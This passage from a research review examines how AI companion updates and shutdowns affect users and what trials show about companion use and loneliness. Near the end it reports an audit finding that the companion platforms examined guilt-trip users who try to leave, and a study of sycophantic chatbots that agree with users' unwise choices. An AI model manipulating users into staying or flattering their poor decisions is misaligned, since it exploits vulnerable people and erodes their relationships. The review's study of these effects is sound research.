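Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The shifts were larger for Replika. This fits its focus on intimate relationships, but Replika's update also differed from ChatGPT's because it removed a specific feature without notice. Many people on a ChatGPT forum use the model for work, so some of the negative posts about GPT-5 were probably unrelated to companionship.

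The mental health figures are shares of posts about loss, so they sound more alarming than shares of all posts would. In their earlier paper, which covers only Replika, De Freitas and colleagues found terms such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" in 0.13% of posts before the update (4 posts) and 0.65% after it (63 posts). These counts are based on what people wrote, not on clinical diagnoses.

A rise in negative posts also doesn't show how many users were upset. In the earlier paper's data, posts rose from 93 a day to 374, and the negative share rose from 25% to 38%. People who are upset have more reason to post, so a forum can become more negative even if the mood of its regular members stays the same. If the usual 93 posts had stayed 25% negative, the other 281 would have needed to be only 42% negative to produce the entire rise. The earlier paper's starting share of 25% is also nearly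 twice the 13% in the 2026 study, so the size of the increase depends on which posts researchers include and how they classify them.

The timing is still good evidence that the Replika update caused the reaction. The daily share of negative posts rose by an average of 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023, but fell by 1 point over the same period in 2022. It fell by 4 points around another Replika update in June 2023, so users don't object to every change.

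Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. They judged that 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the companion and 40 described losing the companion altogether. "Joyful" posts had increased too, mostly because the software had labelled jokes, irony and fond memories as joyful. Automatic labels are therefore a rough guide to what people felt, though most of the sadness seemed to be about the companion.

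### Why an update can feel like a loss

People judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by their moral character, personality and memories. De Freitas and colleagues propose that users judge companions in much the same way. A companion that becomes cold may keep its name, picture and chat history, but it has lost the trait the relationship depended on.

Two surveys of Replika users suggest that many have a lot to lose. In one, 101 users recruited from Reddit rated their relationship with their companion as closer and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend, but less so than with a close family member. In the other, 120 users rated how much they would mourn various things that ceased to exist. They gave their Replika 64 out of 100, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. They expected losing a favourite app to disappoint them about as much as losing Replika, but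 they expected to mourn Replika more, which suggests that the mourning ratings measured something other than strong annoyance with a product.

These users were unusually devoted. Those in the first survey felt about as close to their colleagues as to apps and brands. The researchers suggest that these respondents may be more reclusive and more interested in technology than most people.

The forum data can't show whether perceived discontinuity causes the mourning, so the team also ran experiments. They asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Participants were randomly assigned to read either that the companion was unchanged or that it had become cold and uninterested in deep conversation. Some also read that they could restore the old version.

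| Imagined update | Mourning without a way back | Mourning with the option to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion becomes cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to restore the old companion reduced mourning by about a quarter. When the companion had not changed, the same option increased mourning slightly, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

A further experiment, with 302 users, tested updates that improved the companion.

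| Imagined update | Perceived identity discontinuity | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 18 | 14 |
| Better at understanding language | 46 | 21 |
| Able to talk to and love many users at once | 57 | 40 |

De Freitas and colleagues interpret these results as showing that discontinuity leads to mourning. The table suggests that discontinuity is only part of the explanation. Better language skills made the companion seem much less like its old self, but increased mourning by only 7 points. Love for hundreds of other users made it seem less changed than better language skills did, but increased mourning far more. People seem able to accept a changed companion if the change doesn't threaten the relationship.

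Because the experiment assigned participants at random, it is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the forum posts. But participants were predicting how they would feel about a hypothetical update, and people may adjust to a real one better or worse than they expect.

### Thirty disruptions compared

Two updates are too few to show which kinds of change are hardest on users. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 cases from 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company disrupted users' relationships with their AI companions.

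| What changed | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A service, character or model disappeared | 11 | The companion app Soulmate shut down |
| Users could chat less or keep less history | 7 | Chai limited visible chats to the last 14 days |
| The range of permitted conversation narrowed | 5 | Character.AI restricted romantic chats for teenagers |
| The underlying model changed | 4 | Character.AI introduced a new model, PipSqueak 2 |
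| One way of reaching the companion disappeared | 2 | SpicyChat lost its iPhone app |
| A feature disappeared | 1 | Replika removed erotic roleplay |

Safety or regulation was a reason in 15 cases, business circumstances in 11 and ordinary product development in 5 (one case is counted under two reasons). The researchers also rated each case on four conditions that a company could assess beforehand: whether the change removed something that supported the relationship, whether it affected an especially vulnerable group, whether the company gave adequate notice, and whether it offered practical help such as exporting chats or keeping the old model available.

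For 19 of the cases, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the disruption to 14 days after it. Software estimated what share of each day's posts expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and scored the emotional tone of words associated with grief. In simplified form, the statistical model for each case is

yₜ = α + βt + λxₜ + Dₜ(θ + ψt)

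yₜ is the level of a measure such as anxiety on day t, counted from the disruption, and α + βt is the trend that was already under way. xₜ is the level on the same day in three forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, which the disruption didn't affect. Dₜ is 0 before the disruption and 1 from that day on. The estimate of θ gives the immediate jump, and ψ gives the change in the daily trend afterwards.

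In the average case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. These are relative increases, so if 2% of a forum's posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2% would do so afterwards. The 95% interval for suicidal thoughts also includes a small decrease.

Reactions were worse when the change removed or restricted something that supported the relationship. Compared with other disruptions, the jump in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger, and the jump for loneliness was 35% larger. Where companies offered no practical help, the jump in loneliness was 49% larger. Six other reported differences, including larger jumps in stress and depression, are less well supported because their 95% intervals include zero. One of the six goes against the general pattern, with grief-related language more positive after the changes that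 interrupted relationships most.

Inadequate notice made no clear immediate difference, although depression rose a little faster in the following days. Having a vulnerable user group also had no clear effect. With only 19 cases, the study could easily have missed real effects of either condition. Some of the differences faded quickly. At the estimated rate, the extra loneliness in cases without practical help would disappear after about ten days. The data stop after 14 days, so they can't show whether some users were still grieving months later.

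The software may also have misclassified ordinary complaints as distress. Its classifiers for depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rely on words and short phrases, and were about 90% accurate in earlier tests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 posts express suicidal thoughts, and a classifier labels 90% of the posts in each group correctly. It would flag 18 of the 20, along with 98 of the other 980, so most of the flagged posts would be false alarms. Forum posts saying that an update had "killed" a companion could produce more of them.

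The study by Do and colleagues included most cases only if users had reacted badly, so it can't show how often updates in general upset people. The companies also weren't randomly assigned to offer or withhold help. Those that let users export their chats may have planned the whole change more carefully, which could explain their users' milder reactions.

The study is least informative about changes in personality. The researchers counted a relationship as interrupted only if users lost a feature, a model or a permitted kind of interaction. They therefore gave PipSqueak 2 a low rating for interruption, although users complained that their characters behaved differently. A companion that became colder but kept all its features would get the same low rating, even though coldness produced so much mourning in the experiment.

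### How users notice a change

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with over 27,000 members. About 17% of the posts dealt with model updates and loss. More posts mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT (36.7%) than with Replika (1.6%), perhaps because Replika's users have their own forums.

Some members noticed changes by comparing versions directly, and one called GPT-5 "kinda heartless" next to GPT-4o. Others found that their companion refused things it used to allow, spoke in a different voice or seemed unaware of the relationship. One member felt that their companion was slightly different after every break from talking to it.

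Users who feel that a companion has changed after an update may be right, because a long-term user has seen hundreds of replies and can notice a change in warmth that a check of a single output token would miss. But chance variation or a change in the companion's stored memories could give the same impression. Someone who reads on a forum that an update has ruined the model will also be looking for signs that it has. In a fair test, users would chat with the old and new versions without knowing which was which.

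Asking the companion whether it has changed is no substitute for such a test, because a model's self-reports are weak evidence. One member was upset by such a report, writing that GPT-5 had described itself as a different being from their earlier companion and had refused to pretend otherwise.

### Attempts to rebuild a companion

Forum members have worked out ways to bring a companion back. They save important conversations and retell shared stories to the new model. Some ask the companion to describe its own style, which one member called its "voice DNA", and paste the description into ChatGPT's custom instructions whenever the tone shifts. Others build a customised version of ChatGPT or move to another company's service.

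These methods restore the context but not the old model's dispositions. The new model may use the right nickname and remember the anniversary, yet respond to a sad message differently than the old model did. This could be why some members reported success while others said their companions were nothing like themselves on GPT-5. Keeping access to an old model can also be expensive, and one member had applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for it.

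In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) closely read about 800 posts on endings from five companion forums to study how users make sense of these losses. Many of these users saw their companion as separate from the company's software. They wrote of moving its "essence" to another service, or accused the company of tearing it apart. When a safety filter produced a stock reply, some believed the underlying model had interrupted their companion.

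How people coped seemed to depend on whether they thought the loss was permanent. Those who considered it final tended to look back on the relationship and move on, while those who thought they could reverse it kept trying to repair the companion, sometimes for a long time. One user repeatedly loaded saved conversations into a new chat, watched the companion "glitch, and die again", and described the habit as an addiction. People who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure.

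Users' posts about losing a companion can't show that hope of getting it back prolongs grief, because the people who find it hardest to let go may also be the most likely to believe they can get it back. Their wording is also an unreliable guide to whether they see the loss as permanent, since some users who wrote of a companion's "death" then described its "reincarnation" on another service.

Interviews and surveys let researchers ask about things that people don't post, but the samples come from the same communities. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) combines more than 41,000 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI with interviews and a survey of 43 people from companion communities. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 long-term users, also recruited through Reddit. Someone who was mildly annoyed by GPT-5 and carried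 on, or who quietly cancelled a subscription, is unlikely to appear in either study. De Freitas expects forum users to react more strongly than the average person. These studies also can't show how a broader group would respond to a model change, such as the 27% of Americans who, in a poll cited by Boles, used chatbots for personal matters like relationship advice.

### GPT-4o's retirement and China's rules

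In February 2026, OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, after reversing an earlier removal. Eom and colleagues report that the company moved users to newer GPT-5 models and gave product consolidation and better customisation as its reasons. Some users had lost the same companion twice, and the earlier reversal had given them reason to hope that protest would work again. Eom and colleagues also describe a backlash, but they cite a source from 2025, so it is evidence about the first removal rather than the second.

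China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, with the stated aim of preventing users from becoming dependent. That month, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would switch off their human-like custom agents (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*). The Chinese chatbots Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended custom companions.

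Users' own accounts partly support the concern about dependence. In the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI sample, users acknowledged emotional dependency in 9.5% of posts, but reported less loneliness in 12.2%. They described a clear overall benefit in 25.4% of posts and overall harm in 3.0%. The forum is in English and exists to support people in these relationships, so the balance could be quite different among users in China.

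Grief after a shutdown doesn't show whether the rules are wise. A regulator could see it as proof that people had become too dependent, and a user as proof that the shutdown was cruel. Both could be right, because ending a relationship can hurt someone even if continuing it would have hurt them more. Trials that follow people who keep using companions are a better way to test whether continuing harms them.

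After the suicide of a 14-year-old user and the legal pressure that followed, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November, limiting them to two hours a day at first. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban necessary, but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". A month's notice and a gradual reduction evidently didn't prevent distress, though an overnight ban might have caused more.

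### Proposals for notice, continued access and endings

**Advance notice** is the simplest proposal. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when warned that an immersive AI interaction would end than when it stopped suddenly. The warning helped strongly attached participants most. But an interaction in an experiment is very different from a relationship of several years. Soulmate gave users about a week's notice before it closed, and many still experienced the closure as a death. A company can also announce a new model without making clear that users will lose the old one.

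**Legacy access** means keeping the old model available after an update. De Freitas and colleagues suggest letting users return to earlier versions, as Replika eventually did. Their experiment supports this, but participants who could restore a companion that had turned cold still mourned more than those whose companion had never changed.

Exporting chat history lets people keep their conversations or take them elsewhere. The AI company Inflection let users of its assistant Pi download their chat history when it shifted towards business customers. When Embodied, the maker of a children's robot called Moxie, shut down its service, it supported a community project to preserve the robot's basic functions. An export can serve as a keepsake, but it can't transfer the old model's behaviour to a new one.

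**Planned endings** would give users a chance to say goodbye. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed sample screens for a companion that has a limited lifespan from the start and helps its user practise social skills to use with other people. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary of their work on OpenAI's community forum, also lists gradual "sunset modes" and reviews of the psychological impact before major updates. The designs are meant to start discussion, so they aren't evidence that a farewell would reduce grief.

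The main objection to legacy access is that it can preserve harmful behaviour. Safety or regulation was a reason for half of the disruptions that Do and colleagues collected. If a model encourages delusions or isolates people from their families, keeping it available prolongs the harm, and the users it affects most may be the ones who most want to keep it. Exported chats and character descriptions could help them recreate the behaviour elsewhere. Legacy access could also keep some people in the cycle of repair that Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe, especially if the company might withdraw the model at any time.

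The objection is much weaker when a company retires a model to save money or simplify its product. It could then keep the old version available to existing users until a clear end date. When safety requires an urgent change, the company can still explain it immediately and provide chat exports and sources of support. Do and colleagues also recommend preserving whatever the necessary change doesn't affect. Replika, for example, could have stopped sexual roleplay while training its companions to decline affectionately. Users would still have lost something they valued, but perhaps without feeling that their partner had rejected them.

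The people Eom and colleagues interviewed opposed both banning companions and having no rules at all. The researchers argue that companies control whether a relationship can continue, while users suffer the consequences when it ends. Companies could test which kinds of ending do the least harm. A company that has to retire a model for business reasons could randomly give some users one month's notice and others three, or offer a farewell conversation to a random subset, then ask all of them several months later how they are doing.

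## Trials and long-term studies of companion use

A companion usually stays as warm, available and agreeable as it was the day before. Researchers have studied how this steady behaviour affects users over a single conversation, several weeks and about a year, and the results are less favourable over longer periods.

### Relief on the same day

In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants rated their loneliness before and after a daily chat with a companion. Their ratings fell by about 7.6 points on average, from 36.6 before the chat, though the drop shrank over the week. Loneliness also declined gradually from day to day, including in the control group, perhaps because participants found the daily check-ins supportive.

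*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a later review by the same first author, reports that chatting with a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. Feeling heard seemed to be the main reason. The relief returned each day but didn't build up over the week.

De Freitas describes an experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues in which daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. However, the human pairs had briefly met in person, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Either factor could explain part of the result.

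### Three or four weeks with a chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished (78 with Replika and 77 with the games), the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

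A trial this small could easily miss a modest effect. Researchers often express the difference between two groups as Cohen's d, the difference in their averages divided by the standard deviation. With n people in each group, the smallest effect that a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is about

d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

The trial of three weeks with Replika had 77 people per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.45 standard deviations at the 5% significance level. Detecting an effect of 0.2 with the same probability would take about 390 people per group. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but not against a small one.

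People who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike (correlation 0.40), but lonelier people did not (0.03). Those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships, usually a positive one. Guingrich and Graziano propose that the chatbot affects people's social lives because they see it as humanlike. But they didn't randomly assign people to see it that way, and those who did showed no greater change on the separate social health questionnaire. People who like the chatbot may simply give high ratings to both its humanlikeness and its effect on their relationships.

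*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial of a general assistant by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In the trial, 981 people talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

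Participants' average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but so did the time they spent with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier (β = 0.03, where β is the coefficient from a statistical model), socialised less (β = −0.05) and depended more on the chatbot emotionally (β = 0.10). The model adjusted for people's scores at the start, but the results don't show that longer use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to talk and people having a bad month may have talked more.

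At equal daily use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely than those using text. This result needs similar care because voice also made people talk for longer, an average of 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day, depending on the voice, compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people with equal use therefore no longer compares the randomly assigned groups. Text users who talked for six minutes a day may have been unusually keen, while that much use was typical of voice users.

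### Varying the model's warmth

Trials like these test access to a product, which combines a disposition with an app, a voice and a daily routine. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the disposition itself. They trained a *steering vector* v for seeking a relationship with the user in Llama 3.1 70B. As with Anthropic's persona vectors, adding it to the model's activations h strengthens the trait, and the multiple λ sets by how much:

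h ← h + λv

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 it is very warm, makes jokes, expresses feelings and talks about its own supposed experiences. At λ = −1 it is cold and formal. Unlike a system prompt, this method can adjust the model's behaviour in small, even steps, and users can't easily override it by asking for a different tone.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the UK to one of five values of λ, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares models with positive λ to those with negative λ. The first four measures use a scale from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

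| Outcome | Difference, warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Warmth made the model more appealing and increased attachment, but had no detectable effect on health. The intervals are narrow, so this null result is much more informative than the Replika trial's. But the study compared a warm chatbot with a cold one, so it doesn't show whether either is better than no chatbot.

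The warm models' lead in engagement also shrank, from 11 points over the cold models in the first session to 4 points by the twentieth, as people got used to the warm models and came to like the cold ones more. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the same weeks, especially with warm models. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting the model more while liking it less, a pattern associated with dependence. However, the rise came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect that loss more than a steadily growing need.

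The researchers classified 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less. This figure alone doesn't show that the two changes are linked, because 68% wanted it more over time and 41% liked it less, so 28% would show both by chance if the changes were unrelated. The randomised comparison is better evidence. Talking to a warm model instead of a cold one raised the share of people showing the pattern by roughly four percentage points, or about one person in 23.

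Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5, and people liked the warmest model less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about λ = 0.28. A developer who tunes a companion to what users like in the first few days would therefore probably make it warmer than that, and would overestimate how much users will enjoy it a month later.

After four weeks, people assigned to discuss emotional topics had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those assigned to discuss politics. Fang and colleagues similarly found slightly more loneliness among people assigned personal topics than among those who could choose their own. Both effects are tiny, but neither supports the idea that talking to a general chatbot about one's feelings every day improves mental health.

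### Varying how much the model agrees

Warmth and agreeableness often occur together, but they can have different effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) kept the model's tone the same and varied only how it treated the user's opinions. In their longest study, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user might be acting unwisely, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that agreement could do harm.

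People with the sycophantic version were on average less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), but they spent just as much time with other people. This effect on satisfaction is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person with the sycophantic model would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the model made no difference.

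The sycophantic group also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by people in their lives. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raises the standard by which users judge their friends. The results fit this explanation, but it is less certain than the effect because the researchers randomised only the model's behaviour, not how understood people felt.

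Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys. The result therefore shows that a sycophantic chatbot leaves people less satisfied than a neutral one does, but it doesn't show that either leaves them less satisfied than having no chatbot. The two groups' emotional well-being didn't differ.

Users may not choose the version that is better for them. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. If a company let users choose, many would still end up with a sycophantic companion.

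The two trials had different results on whether people feel better understood over time. In the trial with a sycophantic and a neutral model, people felt increasingly understood by both over three weeks, even though neither model remembered earlier chats. In the steering trial, people felt less understood over time, and the decline was faster with warmer models. People may tire less of agreement than of displays of friendship, but the trials also used different models, topics and questions.

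### About a year of companion use

The longer studies follow people who chose their own companions, since few would let researchers make that choice for a year. Folk and Dunn (2026) followed a panel for 12 months to examine whether turning to AI for companionship predicts later loneliness, and whether loneliness predicts turning to AI. Other researchers cite the study among those that link companion use to outcomes such as greater loneliness. De Freitas considers it one of the strongest studies of whether AI replaces human contact, but notes that it has no comparison group without AI. Measuring both directions helps establish whether loneliness or companion use came first, but it can't rule out a third cause, such as a divorce that increases both.

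Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and intensive use at that point was associated with lower well-being. Intensive use at the start had no significant direct link to later well-being once the researchers accounted for later use and earlier well-being.

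The researchers conclude that reduced contact with other people mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. Their calculation multiplies two associations. A one-standard-deviation increase in chatbot use at follow-up went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each standard deviation more of that time went with 0.14 higher well-being. The part of the link that runs through human contact is therefore

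−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

After accounting for human contact, the remaining link between chatbot use and well-being was −0.06. Zhang and colleagues treat human contact as the main explanation because this remaining link wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.074). But it was about three times as large as the link through human contact, which on these estimates accounts for only a little over a quarter of the total.

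The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers measured time with people only in the second survey, which also measured chatbot use and well-being. Someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and then turn to a chatbot, which would produce the same three associations. Another problem is that 63% of participants didn't return, and those who had used chatbots most intensively were less likely to come back. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but it can't show what happened to the people who left. The researchers also don't know whether Character.AI changed its models during the study, so the results may not describe a companion whose disposition stayed the same.

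*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit posts to cover a similar period. It compared 3,451 Replika users' posts from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum with those of matched users who hadn't written in one. Afterwards, the Replika users expressed more grief, loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the matched users. In interviews, 18 companion users described emotional support and practice for social situations, but also over-reliance and withdrawal.

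Matching makes the groups similar in their earlier posts, but people may start using a companion just as their lives get worse. A user's first forum post also isn't their first day of use. The researchers selected users from posts written between January 2023 and February 2025, a period that includes Replika's removal of erotic roleplay. Some people may have joined the forum because they were upset about losing their companion, so the increase in grief could partly reflect that change rather than ordinary use.

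### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 306 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 services and recorded ChatGPT messages sent from any device.

Loneliness fell further in the two-week group, by 0.099 standard deviations (p = 0.028). These figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero. The two-week group also saw people in person more often and reported more social support, but their mood and broader well-being didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among people who answered the follow-up survey.

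This is the most direct evidence here that AI use can make people lonelier, but it isn't evidence about companions. Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they asked family members or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A businesslike assistant could replace these conversations just as well as a warm one.

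Participants knew which group they were in, and those who complied for two weeks earned $80, compared with $5.71 for one day. This may have affected how they spent their time or answered the questions. Only 74.3% of the control group completed the final survey, compared with 85.9% of the two-week group, but adjusting for this gave similar results. The trial included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

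### Why the results differ

| Study | Random assignment | Causal claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Effect of three weeks' access to Replika |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and topic | Effect of voice and topic, not of longer use |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth of the model, topic and memory | Effect of a warmer model compared with a colder one |
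| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or no AI | Mainly the effect of agreement compared with neutrality |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | Effect of giving up general assistants |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | None without further assumptions |
| Yuan and colleagues | None | None unless matching removed all other differences |

The studies disagree partly because they use different comparison groups. The same chatbot can relieve loneliness more than watching videos does but less than texting a person does. De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which students given a companion designed to support well-being did better than students without one. Any attentive activity looks good compared with receiving nothing, because some of the benefit may come from taking part.

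**The people studied** differ too. Most participants in the trials came from the general population and had little reason to become attached. An average effect near zero could hide benefits for isolated people and harm to others. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that sycophancy had larger effects on people with weaker social ties, but committed companion users might still respond differently.

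Trials also assign people a chatbot they might never have chosen. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 companion users talked to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, they saw it more as they saw their own companion. An assigned chatbot can therefore reproduce some of the experience of a chosen one for people who already have a companion, but newcomers may respond differently.

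Commercial companion apps can include behaviour that research chatbots lack. An audit cited by De Freitas found that all five major companion platforms it examined used emotional manipulation, such as guilt-tripping, when users tried to leave. A trial that asks participants to chat for ten minutes a day over a fixed period can't show how such tactics affect people who would otherwise have stopped for the night.

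Studies of well-being also measure different outcomes. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for and connected, but loneliness differed only slightly between groups. A single survey can't show what caused what, but it does show how a user can truthfully describe a companion as caring while showing no benefit on a loneliness questionnaire.

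None of the trials randomly assigned committed companion users to keep or give up their companion for several months. The abstention method could be extended to these users, but the results would be hard to interpret. People who gave up a companion might become lonelier from grief even if using it had been making them lonelier. Researchers would have to follow them long enough for the grief to fade.
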